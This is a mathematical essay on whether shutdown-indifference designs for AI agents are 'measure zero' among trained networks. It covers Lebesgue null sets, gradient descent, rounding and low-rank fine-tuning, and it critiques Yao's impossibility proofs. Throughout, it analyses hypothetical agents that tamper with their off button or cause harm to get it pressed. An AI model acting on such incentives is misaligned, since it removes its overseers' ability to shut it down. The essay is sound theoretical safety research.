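# Which probability measure makes a safety design "measure zero" for trained networks

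## What it means to say that a safety design has measure zero

In measure theory, the mathematics of length, area, volume and probability, a set has measure zero when its size is zero, as a single point on a line has zero length. Some designs for safe AI work only if a quantity inside the system takes one exact value. Critics object that systems with that value have measure zero among all the systems that training could produce, so training will miss them. But a set can have measure zero under one measure and a substantial size under another, and much of the disagreement is about which measure critics should use.

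### The shutdown example

The usual example is an AI agent with an off button. Its makers want it to shut down when someone presses the button, to leave the button alone otherwise, and to do useful work until then. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a small model of this problem. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes, and the agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility over what might happen. Utility tracks success at the agent's ordinary task unless the programmers press the button, in which case the agent gets a fixed utility for shutting down.

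Suppose the agent can get 40 units of utility by staying on and 30 by shutting down. A trick that cuts the chance of a shutdown button press from 50% to 10% then gains it 0.4 × 10 = 4 units, so the agent will use the trick if it expects to use up less than 4 units doing so. If shutting down instead gives 50 units, the agent will give up some utility to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general, and they warn that the second kind of agent might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press the button. Within the model, they fix this by setting the utility of shutting down exactly equal to what the agent can get by staying on, here 40.

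The *preference gap*, written g, is the value of staying on minus the value of being shut down. An action that lowers the chance of shutdown by δ is worth δ × g to the agent. The agent therefore has a reason to resist shutdown if g is positive and to seek it if g is negative, so the target is g = 0, which Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls a knife edge. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the same target in terms of behaviour: the agent should turn down every chance to spend resources on getting the button pressed or unpressed.

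Even here, the requirement that g be exactly 0 depends on an assumption. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates Thornley's theorem that an agent with a preference either way will reliably tamper with the button. One of its premises is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering, not about tampering itself. An agent that disliked tampering could have a nonzero g and still leave the button alone. The running example excludes such agents and stipulates that the design is safe only if g is exactly 0.

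A programmer who writes an agent's utility function by hand can, in theory, easily make the agent exactly indifferent between two branches. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) defines indifference as equal expected utilities, U(S) = U(T). It makes them equal by subtracting the first branch's average utility from the second's and adding the difference to the utility of every outcome in the first. A neural network's values come from training instead, and the objection is about whether training would ever produce a gap of exactly 0 between the two expected utilities.

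### Weights, loss and the safe set

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The number of weights can reach the trillions (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). A setting of all the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The *loss* L measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from a random setting w and repeatedly takes a small step downhill, w ← w − η∇L(w), where ∇L is the slope of the loss and η sets the step size.

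Suppose a toy agent has two weights, a and b, and values staying on at a × b and being shut down at 6. The *parametrization* is the map from weights to the function that the network computes. Here it sends (a, b) to ab, so (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−2, −3) are three weight settings for the same agent. The gap between the two values is g = ab − 6. The safe set, meaning all weight settings with a gap of 0, is the curve ab = 6, which has infinitely many points.

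The loss in this example is the squared gap, (ab − 6)². This choice favors the safety design because it rewards the property that safety needs, while a real training objective might reward something else. Starting from a = b = 2 with η = 0.01, the gap goes from −2 to −1.67 to −1.38 and keeps approaching 0, but doesn't reach it in any finite number of steps.

### Measures and null sets

A *measure* assigns sizes to sets so that the size of a whole is the sum of the sizes of its non-overlapping parts. Counting is a measure, and it gives a set with three members size 3. *Lebesgue measure* is ordinary length, area or volume, extended to any number of dimensions. The interval from 2 to 5 has Lebesgue measure 3. A *probability measure* gives the whole space size 1. For a fair die, each face gets 1/6.

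A *null set* is a set to which a given measure assigns size zero. If the measure is area, a point is null, and so is the toy agent's curve ab = 6, even though it contains infinitely many points. If the measure is volume in three dimensions, a surface is null. A null set can even have members arbitrarily close to every number on the line, as the fractions do. To show that the fractions have total length zero, we can list them and cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, the third with one of length ε/8, and so on. These intervals have total length at most ε, and ε can be any positive number, however small.

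*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) includes a lemma stating that if a polynomial is not zero everywhere, the points where it equals zero form a set of Lebesgue measure zero. So if an agent's gap is a polynomial in its weights and is not zero everywhere, its safe set has no volume in weight space.

An event with probability zero can still happen. If a number is drawn uniformly at random from between 0 and 1, each possible result has probability zero before the draw, yet one of them occurs. This does not answer the critics, because their objection concerns a set specified in advance, and it would be foolish to bet that a draw will land in such a set if its probability is zero.

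Whether a Lebesgue-null set has probability zero depends on the distribution. A distribution is *absolutely continuous* if it gives probability zero to every such set, as the bell curve does. An *atom* is a single point with positive probability, and a distribution on the line or in weight space that has one is not absolutely continuous. Daily rainfall has an atom at zero because many days have no rain, while the chance of exactly 4 millimetres is zero. If preference gaps were distributed like rainfall, a gap of exactly 0 might be common. A distribution without atoms can also fail to be absolutely continuous, for instance if all its probability is spread smoothly along the curve ab = 6.

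### The objection in four steps

With these terms the objection becomes a short chain.

1. The safe set is a null set in some space, such as the space of weight settings.
2. The trained network is a random draw from some distribution on that space.
3. That distribution gives null sets probability zero.
4. A near miss is unsafe: an agent whose gap is merely close to 0 still has a reason to interfere with its button.

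If all four hold, training produces an unsafe agent with probability 1.

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that for ReLU networks, a common type built from piecewise-linear units, the safe set has Lebesgue measure zero in weight space, and that a generic training path from almost every starting point never meets it. Neither argument holds in general. Yao infers that the safe set has measure zero because it has no interior, meaning that no safe point is surrounded by a small ball of safe points. But a set with no interior can have positive measure. The irrational numbers between 0 and 1 contain no interval, yet their total length is 1. The claim about paths requires the safe set to have at least two fewer dimensions than the space around it, and a single equation such as g = 0 usually removes only one. A continuous path from negative g to positive g therefore has to cross the safe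 set, though whether training stops there remains an open question.

A better argument that trained weights avoid null sets starts with how the weights are chosen. Engineers commonly draw the starting weights from an absolutely continuous distribution, such as a bell curve. For linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies by its weights, *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* proves that the gradient descent map is non-singular, meaning that the points one step carries into a null set also form a null set. The starting weights have probability zero of being among those points, so the network has probability zero of landing in the null set after one step. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of steps. The toy agent is a linear network, so with randomly drawn starting weights it has probability zero of having a gap of exactly 0 at any particular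 step. Yet in a run like the one above the gap tends to 0, so the limit of a run can lie in a null set that the run has probability zero of reaching at any finite step.

Defenders of exact designs dispute different steps in the critics' argument. One reply is that weight space is the wrong space to measure in, and that the safe set may have a substantial measure among functions. Another is that the safe weights are *non-generic* (a property is generic if it holds everywhere except on a null set), but that learning tends to find such weights. A defender might also doubt that a random draw is a good model of training when engineers choose the objective with the safe set in mind. Or a defender could accept that training will narrowly miss the safe set but argue that a tiny gap does no harm.

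### What the randomness could be about

A single paper can use "measure" in several senses. Yao uses Lebesgue measure over weights, a prior (a probability distribution fixed before seeing any data), and elsewhere a count of functions. With m on-off inputs there are 2^(2^m) possible yes-or-no functions, so if only one is safe, the safe share is 1 in 16 for two inputs and 1 in 65,536 for four. Both shares are small but above zero, and neither determines how often training finds the safe function.

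Theorems about training are often more explicit about what varies. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) varies the initial weights and shows that training drives a neuron's weights to zero only from a measure-zero set of initializations. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) gives conditions under which gradient descent from a uniformly random start has probability zero of ending at a strict saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downward in some direction. *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) instead fixes the initial weights and proves that gradient descent avoids certain singular points for almost all training targets, the outputs that the network has to learn. In *On non-approximability of zero loss global L^2 minimizers by gradient descent*, Chen and Muñoz Ewald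 (2023) use "non-generic" to describe the training inputs. A network with too few weights to fit arbitrary data can reach zero loss only if those inputs have a special arrangement.

Claims about goals have the same ambiguity. When Soares and colleagues remark that an agent with "almost any utility function" has incentives to prevent its own shutdown, they are varying the goal. Levine poses an open problem about a network that learns to collect a coin from examples in which the coin usually sits at the right-hand end. The problem is to find the probability, over the random initialization, that the trained network has learned to move right rather than to go to the coin. Here the task is fixed, and the randomness comes from the starting weights, through training.

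The *posterior* is the prior over weights after reweighting by how well each setting fits the data. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, write it as

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n L(w)),

where φ is the prior, n the number of training examples and L the average loss on them. If the prior is absolutely continuous, so is the posterior for any finite amount of data. Lau and colleagues nonetheless describe the effect of one null set, the degenerate weights around which small changes leave the network's function as it was, as "far from negligible", and they gauge it with a number called the learning coefficient.

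Computers store weights with finite precision. A 16-bit format can represent at most 65,536 different values, so the toy agent has at most about 4.3 billion weight settings. If each setting counts equally, only the empty set has measure zero.

| Candidate measure | The random draw |
|---|---|
| Lebesgue volume over weights | A weight setting, picked uniformly from some bounded region (the whole of weight space has infinite volume, so no uniform draw from it exists) |
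| Initialization distribution | The starting weights, before any training |
| Induced distribution over functions | A function, obtained by drawing weights at random and passing them through the parametrization |
| Posterior | A weight setting, with probability in proportion to its prior weight and its fit to the data |
| Distribution of trained weights | The weights at the end of a training run, which vary with the starting weights and with any other randomness in the run, such as the order of the examples |
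| Count over stored numbers | One of the finitely many weight settings that the computer can represent, all equally likely |
| Distribution over training objectives | The objective itself: the goal, or the data and targets that define the loss |

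## The case that training will miss an exact target

If an agent is exactly indifferent between staying on and shutting down, the slightest improvement to either option breaks the tie and gives the agent a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Critics of exact designs start from this fact, but to show that training will miss exact indifference, they also need facts about weights and gradient descent. Mathematicians have proved most of those facts.

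### Why a tie is so fragile

How closely the value of shutting down must match the value of staying on depends on how much the agent loses by interfering. In the model from Soares and colleagues, suppose again that staying on is worth 40 units and that a trick cuts the chance of a button press from 50% to 10%. If using the trick makes the agent lose 1 unit whenever it stays on, their formula implies that the agent will use it if shutting down is worth less than 37.75. With the same loss, the agent will use a trick that raises the chance of a press from 50% to 90% if shutting down is worth more than 40.25. Between those values, it will use neither trick. If the loss is only 0.1 units, this range narrows to between 39.775 and 40.025, and it shrinks towards 40 as the loss approaches zero.

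The tie also has to last. An agent that is indifferent today may win the lottery tomorrow. It can then achieve more by staying on, so it gains a reason to prevent its shutdown. Soares and colleagues deal with this by adapting Armstrong's method. They add a correction to the utility of shutting down:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here a is the agent's first action, U_N is its utility function for ordinary work, U_S is its utility function for shutting down, and E is the average over what might happen. The corrected agent won't give up any utility, however little, to change the chance of a press. It has other faults, though, such as that it would rig the button to go off after bad news. If the agent acts and observes many times, every partial history needs its own correction. A programmer can write one formula that computes all the corrections, but a network has to learn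 values that balance in every situation it might meet, so training has many exact targets to hit.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of agents. The agent chooses between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over its possible lives. Thornley assumes that its preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. They are also assumed to be *transitive*, meaning that if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. Finally, Thornley assumes that the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what other options are available.

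If the agent has no preference between X and Y, and X+ is a slightly better version of X, then the agent must prefer X+ to Y. Completeness means its lack of preference is exact indifference, so it likes X at least as much as Y. If it also liked Y at least as much as X+, then by transitivity it would like X at least as much as X+, which contradicts the assumption that X+ is better. The same reasoning works for a slightly worse version of X, and for changes to Y.

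Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its life can be short or long, and in either case it can find between 0 and 5 facts. Among lives of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Each short life can tie with at most one long life, because the agent never ranks two long lives equally. So at most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties, and in at least 30 the agent prefers one life to the other.

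Such preferences matter because Thornley proved that an agent with a preference either way will reliably tamper with its button. The theorem applies when the agent's choice affects only the chance of a press. Its main condition is that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of getting X.

Even an exact tie may not be enough if the agent is patient. Suppose it is indifferent between earning 6 units now and 2 later, and earning 6 now and then shutting down. Being patient, it might prefer 5 now and 4 later to 6 now and 2 later. By transitivity, it then prefers 5 now and 4 later to 6 now and a shutdown, so it will give up a unit today to keep running tomorrow. If it also prefers 6 now and 2 later to 7 now and 0 later, it will give up a unit today to be off tomorrow rather than stay on and earn nothing. Thornley proves a general version of this result and argues that an agent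 with no patience would be of little use.

A design might avoid this result by dropping one of its assumptions. Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. The correction f drops the assumption that preferences don't depend on which other options are available. If the best the agent can do by staying on rises from 40 to 50, f raises the value of shutting down to 50 as well, so shutting down now beats an outcome worth 40 that it previously tied with.

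### From preferences to weights

In the later paper on POST-agency, Thornley describes the tie as a knife edge and writes, "We'll rarely get it." "Rarely" fits the pairs of lives that a single agent compares, such as the 6 ties in 36, but it doesn't describe how many agents have the tie that safety needs. Thornley models an agent that has already finished training, and the theorems include no weights and no probability distribution over agents. They are therefore compatible with a training method that always produces the one tie an engineer asks for. To rule that out, critics have to treat the gap as a function g(w) of the weights, and ask how large the set with g(w) = 0 is and whether training can reach it.

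The toy agent's gap, ab − 6, is a polynomial, so its zeros have no area. Real networks also use exponentials and other non-polynomial functions, but many of these are still *real-analytic*, meaning that near every point they equal a convergent power series, which is like a polynomial with infinitely many terms. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof that if a real-analytic function on a connected open region isn't zero everywhere, its zeros form a null set.

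Near a point where the function is zero but its slope isn't, the zeros form a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, so they have no volume. All the zeros of ab − 6 are of this kind. Where the slope is also zero, Mityagin uses the function's derivatives. For example, the toy agent's loss, (ab − 6)², has zero slope all along the curve ab = 6, but its derivative with respect to a, 2b(ab − 6), is zero on the curve and has a nonzero slope there. Such a derivative always exists, because a real-analytic function whose derivatives all vanish at one point is zero across the whole region. There are countably many derivatives, and each contributes a null set, so the zeros together form a null set.

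This covers much of what engineers use today. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, Wang (2026) shows that the usual parts of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, are real-analytic in their weights. These parts include softmax attention, smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, and layer normalization with a small constant to prevent division by zero. A network built from them is also real-analytic, so if it outputs one value for staying on and another for shutting down, the difference between the two is real-analytic. ReLU networks are an exception and can output exact zeros over whole regions of weight space.

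The value of staying on may be the value of the best available action, and a maximum can have kinks even if every action's value is smooth. This does little to help defenders of exact designs, because whenever the best action ties with shutting down, some particular action does too. With finitely many actions, the safe set therefore lies inside a finite union of null sets, one for each action, unless some action ties with shutting down at every weight setting.

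By Mityagin's result, a gap is zero either only on a null set or everywhere. Engineers can make it zero everywhere by building the tie into the network, for instance by using one output for both values, so that training doesn't have to find it. The critics' argument applies to networks that have to learn the tie. For those networks, extra requirements can only shrink the safe set. If the agent has to balance its values in a thousand situations, the safe set lies inside the zero set for each one, so the whole safe set is null if even one gap isn't zero everywhere.

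### Whether gradient descent can reach the safe set

If the starting weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, the network has probability zero of starting in a null set. But training moves the weights, and a training step could in principle move widely scattered starting points onto a null set. Suppose an agent's gap is a single weight w and the loss is w². The slope is 2w, so a step of size 0.5 takes w to w − 0.5 × 2w = 0, and every run reaches a gap of exactly 0 in one step. With a step size of 0.25, each step halves w, and no run that starts away from 0 ever reaches it.

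Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, prove that this kind of collapse is exceptional. For almost all step sizes, the gradient descent map is non-singular, so a step can't carry a set with positive volume into a null set. Earlier work on training either assumed this or relied on restrictive conditions, such as small step sizes. The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and softmax attention layers. The loss function must be analytic and the activation functions piecewise analytic, which allows for ReLU. The training data can be anything, although for convolutional layers the proof excludes a null set of datasets. The result also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random sample of the data, and for step sizes that change during training.

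The proof is based on how a step changes small volumes. Near a given point, a step multiplies volume by the absolute value of det(I − ηH), where η is the step size and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. Where this factor isn't zero, the step is locally invertible and can't map a set of positive volume to a null set. Where the loss is analytic, the determinant is too, so its zeros form a null set unless it is zero throughout a region. This requires the loss to have a curvature of exactly 1/η throughout the region, as in the example above, where the curvature is 2 and the step size is 0.5. Most of the difficulty comes from the kinks in ReLU networks. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar handle these by showing, layer by layer, that the loss is analytic outside a null set.

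The phrase "almost all step sizes" uses another measure, length on the line of possible step sizes. Engineers usually pick round numbers such as 0.001, and round numbers are a null set, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular popular step size works. This seems a minor worry, because for a given loss the proof leaves at most a countable list of bad step sizes, and each of them requires a curvature that stays exactly constant over some region. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar call the exceptions negligible in practice.

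For each number of steps, the starting points that lead into the safe set form a null set. A union of countably many null sets is also null, so the critics can conclude that a run with random starting weights has probability zero of landing in the safe set at any step. Some starting points do lead there. With a step size of 0.01, for example, the toy agent goes from a = b ≈ 5.95 to exactly ab = 6 in one step. But the set of such points has zero area, so a draw from a bell curve has probability zero of landing on one.

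The gap can also change sign without ever being zero, because gradient descent moves in jumps. The gap can go from −0.3 to 0.2 in one step and miss the safe set, which a continuous path would have to cross. In this respect, the theorem about steps supports the critics' case more strongly than a theorem about smooth paths could.

Critics of exact designs are applying a standard method to a new set. Optimization theorists also set aside null sets, for purposes unrelated to safety. Wang, for instance, proves under fairly mild assumptions that, from all starting points outside a null set, gradient descent gets close to a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero.

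The existing proofs don't cover every network or training algorithm. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar expect their proof to extend to residual networks, in which layers pass their inputs forward alongside their outputs, but they don't carry this out. For smooth transformers, two existing results can be combined to cover this case. Wang's result includes residual connections, and Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove non-singularity for any analytic loss, regardless of the network. The extensions to recurrent networks with ReLU units and to other training algorithms remain conjectures. The second matters more because engineers usually train language models with methods such as Adam, which adjusts each weight's step using running averages of past slopes. A similar theorem for Adam seems likely, but it needs its own proof. All of these results apply only to finite runs, since the limit of an infinitely long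 run can lie in a null set.

### Operations that produce exact values

The argument also assumes that the computer works with exact real numbers and that only gradient steps change the weights, but neither assumption is quite true in practice.

*Rounding* sends an interval of numbers to a single value. Suppose an engineer trains the toy agent and then rounds both weights to the nearest whole number to save memory. Every setting with a between 1.5 and 2.5 and b between 2.5 and 3.5 becomes (2, 3), which has a gap of exactly 0. These settings fill a square of area 1, so the rounded agent has a positive probability of being safe. Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds, but much more finely. If two values were each drawn independently and uniformly from the same 1,000 stored numbers, they would tie about once in 1,000 runs. The probability of a tie is therefore above zero, but too low to rely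 on.

*Pruning* sets small weights to exactly 0, usually to reduce the compute needed to run a network. It can therefore move a region with positive volume onto a surface where some weights are 0. Whether this helps depends on where the safe set is. If the gap is a single weight, pruning can make the agent exactly safe, but the toy agent has a gap of −6 when either weight is set to 0.

Some penalties on large weights also create exact zeros, depending on the algorithm used to apply them. An *L1 penalty* adds c|w| to the loss for each weight w, where c is a positive constant. Engineers can apply it by moving each weight towards zero by ηc after every step, or setting it to exactly 0 if it is already within ηc of zero. If they instead run plain gradient descent on the penalized loss, the weights tend to cross zero repeatedly. That loss is still analytic outside a null set, so the non-singularity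 theorem applies and exact zeros have probability zero.

*Clipping*, which forces every weight to stay between, say, −1 and 1, piles up probability at the two limits in a similar way.

All these operations give positive probability to some null sets, so the general argument fails. A defender of an exact design still has to explain why the safe set would be one of those sets.

### Yao's stronger claims

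The argument so far applies only to safe sets without volume, and if a design can tolerate small errors, its safe set may well have volume. Yao claims to prove that for ReLU networks, even the policies that are safe by a margin have Lebesgue measure zero. If that were true, tolerating small errors wouldn't help.

A *policy* here is a function from inputs to outputs. In the proof, Yao defines the safety margin M(w) as the smallest distance between any possible input and the network's decision boundary, which separates safe from unsafe behaviour. A policy is robustly safe if M(w) is at least ε, for some chosen ε > 0.

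Yao argues by contradiction, supposing that the robustly safe settings have positive volume. By a standard theorem, the set then contains a *density point* w₀, meaning that the share of a ball around w₀ that the set fills approaches 100% as the ball shrinks. Yao notes that M changes continuously with the weights, and claims that an arbitrarily small nudge in the direction that reduces M can bring the margin below ε. Every ball around w₀ would then contain settings outside the robustly safe set, which supposedly contradicts the choice of w₀.

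The claim about small nudges is false if the margin at w₀ is above ε. For example, if ε is 0.1, the margin at w₀ is 0.3, and the margin changes by at most 1 unit per unit of distance in weight space, then every setting less than 0.2 from w₀ has a margin above 0.1 and is robustly safe. More generally, continuity guarantees that some ball around w₀ is entirely safe, and a ball has positive volume. The theorem therefore contradicts Yao's own premise for any network that can achieve a safe margin above ε. The last step is also wrong, since a set with no interior can still have positive measure.

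A network with one ReLU unit is enough to give a counterexample. Let the inputs x run from 0 to 1, let the output be max(0, x − w), and count any positive output as harmful. The boundary between harmless and harmful inputs is at x = w. With ε = 0.1, the policy is robustly safe for every w from 1.1 upwards, and this set of values has infinite length.

Yao's own experiment also counts against the measure-zero claim. Yao sampled 50,000 random linear policies and estimated how often each would cause harm. For 186 of them (0.372%), the probability of harm was below the chosen safety threshold of 1%. If the safe policies had been a null set under the sampling distribution, the expected number found would have been zero, yet Yao presents the result as support for the measure-zero theorem. Policies that meet this threshold are uncommon, at about 1 in 270, but a few hundred random draws would probably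 include one. Yao elsewhere estimates that finding the safe set for a network with a million weights would take around 2^1,000,000 random starts. Linear policies are much simpler than such networks, so the experiment doesn't give the right figure for them, but it doesn't support Yao's estimate either.

In a separate theorem, Yao tries to extend impossibility results from perfect safety to near-perfect safety. A policy's error is how far it departs from perfect safety. Yao starts from the premise that policies with zero error have measure zero and concludes that, for every ε, policies with error up to ε also have measure zero. The proof picks a smaller tolerance δ and treats the policies with error up to ε as a subset of those with error up to δ. In fact, the second set is a subset of the first, just as every policy with an error of at most 0.5% has an error of at most 1%. Yao also assumes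 that error changes continuously with the weights. Under that assumption, if an unrestricted weight space contains even one perfectly safe setting, all the settings close enough to it have an error below ε, and together they have positive volume.

Yao's other main geometric claim is that training paths almost never meet the safe set. Yao derives it from three axioms:

- The safe set has dimension strictly less than n − 1, where n is the number of weights.
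- The distribution of starting weights is absolutely continuous.
- For almost every start outside the safe set, the training path never enters the safe set.

The last axiom already states the conclusion except for runs that start inside the safe set, and the other two axioms rule those out. Yao reports that a formal check of the core theorems was in progress in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean could accept this derivation because the result does follow from the axioms, but that would not be evidence about training.

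The first axiom also needs its own argument, since a single equation such as g = 0 usually removes only one dimension. The axiom is more plausible if safety requires many independent ties, as it might for an agent that has to balance its values separately in every situation.

Yao justifies the avoidance axiom with transversality theory, which studies how curves and surfaces typically intersect. A typical curve in three-dimensional space misses a given line, but the path of gradient descent isn't a typical curve, because it follows the slope of the loss. If the loss is a² + b², for example, the origin has two fewer dimensions than the plane around it, yet with small steps every path heads straight for it. A path may not reach the origin in finite time, but it gets arbitrarily close, while a typical curve would pass by at some distance. Critics can find a sounder version of the claim in the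 theorem of Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, which applies to null sets of any dimension and derives the avoidance from how gradient descent works. However, the theorem gives no reason to expect training to miss by a wide margin.

Yao's last argument about null sets uses PAC-Bayes theory, which gives upper limits on the average error of a predictor drawn at random from a learned distribution Q. These limits depend on the *KL divergence* between Q and a prior P, which measures how far learning has moved from P. The divergence is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a set that has probability zero under P. Yao assumes that the safe set has prior probability zero and that every policy outside it carries at least a fixed minimum risk. Yao argues that the divergence has to be finite with finite data, so Q also gives the safe set probability zero, and the average risk can't fall below that minimum.

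This argument relies on mistaking a missing guarantee for an obstacle to learning. An infinite divergence makes the PAC-Bayes bound uninformative, but it doesn't stop a learning algorithm from producing Q. The assumption of a fixed minimum risk also conflicts with Yao's assumption that error varies continuously, which implies that policies very close to a perfectly safe one have very little risk.

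The result also depends entirely on the prior. Suppose the prior P gives the safe set a probability of one half, for instance by spreading half its probability along the toy agent's curve ab = 6. A learned distribution that is proportional to P within the safe set and zero elsewhere then has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. Even if the safe set's prior probability were one in a million, the divergence would be only about 13.8. Yao gets an infinite divergence by choosing a prior under which the safe set is null, so we can't use the argument to judge whether that prior is the right one.

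## The case that volume over weights is the wrong yardstick

Critics of exact designs measure the safe set by its volume in weight space. Defenders can object that weights are only one way to describe a network. An engineer could also use rescaled weights or the function the network computes, and the safe set might have a different size under each description. The objection holds for most sets, but a set with zero volume still has zero volume after any smooth, invertible change of description.

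### What a change of coordinates can change

Suppose φ is a smooth map that gives every weight setting a new label, and suppose it has a smooth inverse. Near a setting w, φ stretches volume by the factor |det Dφ(w)|, where Dφ is the matrix of φ's partial derivatives. A set E therefore has the following volume in the new coordinates:

vol(φ(E)) = ∫_E |det Dφ(w)| dw

If E is null, the integral over it is zero, so φ(E) is null too. The same argument for the inverse map shows that φ can't turn a set with positive volume into a null set. But φ can change the volume of such a set, because the stretching factor doesn't have to be 1.

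For example, let r be the value an agent gives to shutting down divided by the value it gives to staying on, and suppose we know only that r lies between 1/3 and 3. If we treat r as uniform over that range, the chance that the agent prefers staying on (r < 1) is (2/3) ÷ (8/3), or 25%. We could equally well have worked with 1/r, which also lies between 1/3 and 3. If we treat 1/r as uniform, the chance that the agent prefers staying on is 75%. This is a version of an old puzzle about mixtures of wine and water. Yet exact indifference, r = 1, has probability zero either way. (The Jeffreys prior, a standard tool in Bayesian statistics, gives the same probabilities in all such coordinates.)

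Defenders therefore can't rescue an exact design just by relabelling the weights. They need a map that sends many weight settings to the same point, a change in the number of dimensions, or a distribution that already puts positive probability on a null set, as one with an atom does.

Smoothness also matters, because a map that is only continuous and invertible can stretch a null set to positive length. For example, the "devil's staircase" is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 while staying flat outside a certain null set. Adding it to x gives such a map, which stretches that null set to length 1. Ordinary network layers contain nothing so irregular, so this exception is of little use to a defender.

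### Gaps that are often exactly zero

Suppose an agent's preference gap is a single weight w, which follows a standard normal distribution. The gap is exactly 0 with probability zero. If the weight instead passes through a ReLU, the gap is max(0, w), which is 0 for every negative w. The gap is then exactly 0 with probability 1/2, so its distribution has an atom at 0 even though the distribution of w has no atoms.

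The gap gets its probabilities from the weights by a simple rule:

P(gap is in B) = P(w is such that g(w) is in B)

Moving from weights to functions therefore never changes the probability that a network is safe, provided that the functions inherit their probabilities from the weights. With the ReLU, a whole half-line of weights produces a gap of 0, so we can't conclude that this gap has probability zero just because it is a single point on the line of possible gaps. By Mityagin's theorem, a network with only real-analytic parts can't have such a half-line unless the gap is zero for all weights.

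If the loss is the squared gap, the step size determines whether training enlarges the atom. A run that starts at a negative w stays there, because the slope is zero. From a positive w, small steps shrink the weight but never bring it to 0, so half of all runs end with a gap of exactly 0, the same share as at the start. With a step size of 0.6, a positive w jumps to −0.2w, so every run has a gap of exactly 0 after one step. This is consistent with Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar's theorem that gradient steps almost never carry a set with volume into a null set, because the safe set here is a half-line, which has infinite length and so is not null.

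The atom also has to include agents that do useful work. Suppose an agent values staying on at max(0, u) and shutting down at max(0, v), where u and v are independent standard normal weights. It is exactly indifferent with probability 1/4, which is the probability that both values are 0. Among agents that value staying on at more than 0, exact indifference still has probability zero. An agent that does useful work presumably values some outcomes above others, so a defender can't rely on dead units alone.

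### Gaps that are often almost zero

A map can also leave the exact target null while making near misses much more common. Suppose that the gap is a product of independent weights, each uniform between −1 and 1. With one weight, the chance that the gap is within 0.01 of zero is 1%. With two weights a and b, the product is certain to be that small if |a| is at most 0.01, and otherwise it is that small with probability 0.01/|a|. Averaging over a gives

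P(|ab| ≤ t) = t + t ln(1/t),

which is about 5.6% for t = 0.01. For three weights, the same calculation adds a term t (ln(1/t))²/2 and brings the chance to about 16%. Yet a product is exactly 0 only if one of its factors is, so exact zero has probability zero however many factors there are.

| Weights multiplied | Gap within 0.01 of 0 | Gap within 0.01 of 0.5 | Gap exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
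| 2 | 5.6% | 0.69% | 0 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.24% | 0 |
| 4 | 32% | 0.06% | 0 |

Multiplying weights makes small values more common and other values rarer. If safety required the product to be 0.5, extra factors would make products close to 0.5 rarer. The example therefore helps a defender only if the design requires a value that the network's structure already makes common. Zero is a natural candidate, but the preference gap is a difference between two values, and a network need not compute it as a product.

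These figures matter only if a near miss is good enough. If it is, the exact target's zero volume isn't useful information, because it is the same in every row of the table, while the chance of a near miss varies by a factor of 32.

### Training inside a null set

Engineers often restrict training to a null set on purpose. In *low-rank fine-tuning*, they freeze a trained weight matrix W₀ and learn an update of the form ABᵀ, where A and B are tall, thin matrices. If W₀ is 4096 by 4096 and A and B have 16 columns each, the update has *rank* at most 16, meaning its columns all lie in a space of at most 16 dimensions.

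Low-rank fine-tuning at rank 16 changes a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix by adding a product BA, where B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096. A and B together contain 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, but 256 of these dimensions are redundant, because we can multiply A by any invertible 16 by 16 matrix and cancel the effect in B. The possible updates therefore form a set with 130,816 dimensions, about 0.8% of the 16,777,216 dimensions of the full matrix space, so the set has zero volume in that space. Low-rank fine-tuning always produces one of these updates, but a critic who used volume over full matrices would conclude that training has probability zero of doing so.

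In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) study Bayesian networks, which keep a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting. They write each m by n weight matrix as W = ABᵀ, where A and B each have r columns. They prove that if r is smaller than both m and n, any distribution over A and B gives a distribution over W that is *singular* with respect to Lebesgue measure. This means the distribution over W gives probability 1 to a set with Lebesgue measure 0, in this case the set of matrices with rank at most r.

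A product ABᵀ can't have rank above r, so the distribution of W gives probability 1 to the set of matrices with rank at most r. That set has zero volume, because a matrix belongs to it only if certain determinants of its entries, which are polynomials, are all zero. The distribution therefore has no density. It needn't have atoms either. If A and B are Gaussian, every individual matrix has probability zero, and the probability is spread across the low-rank set.

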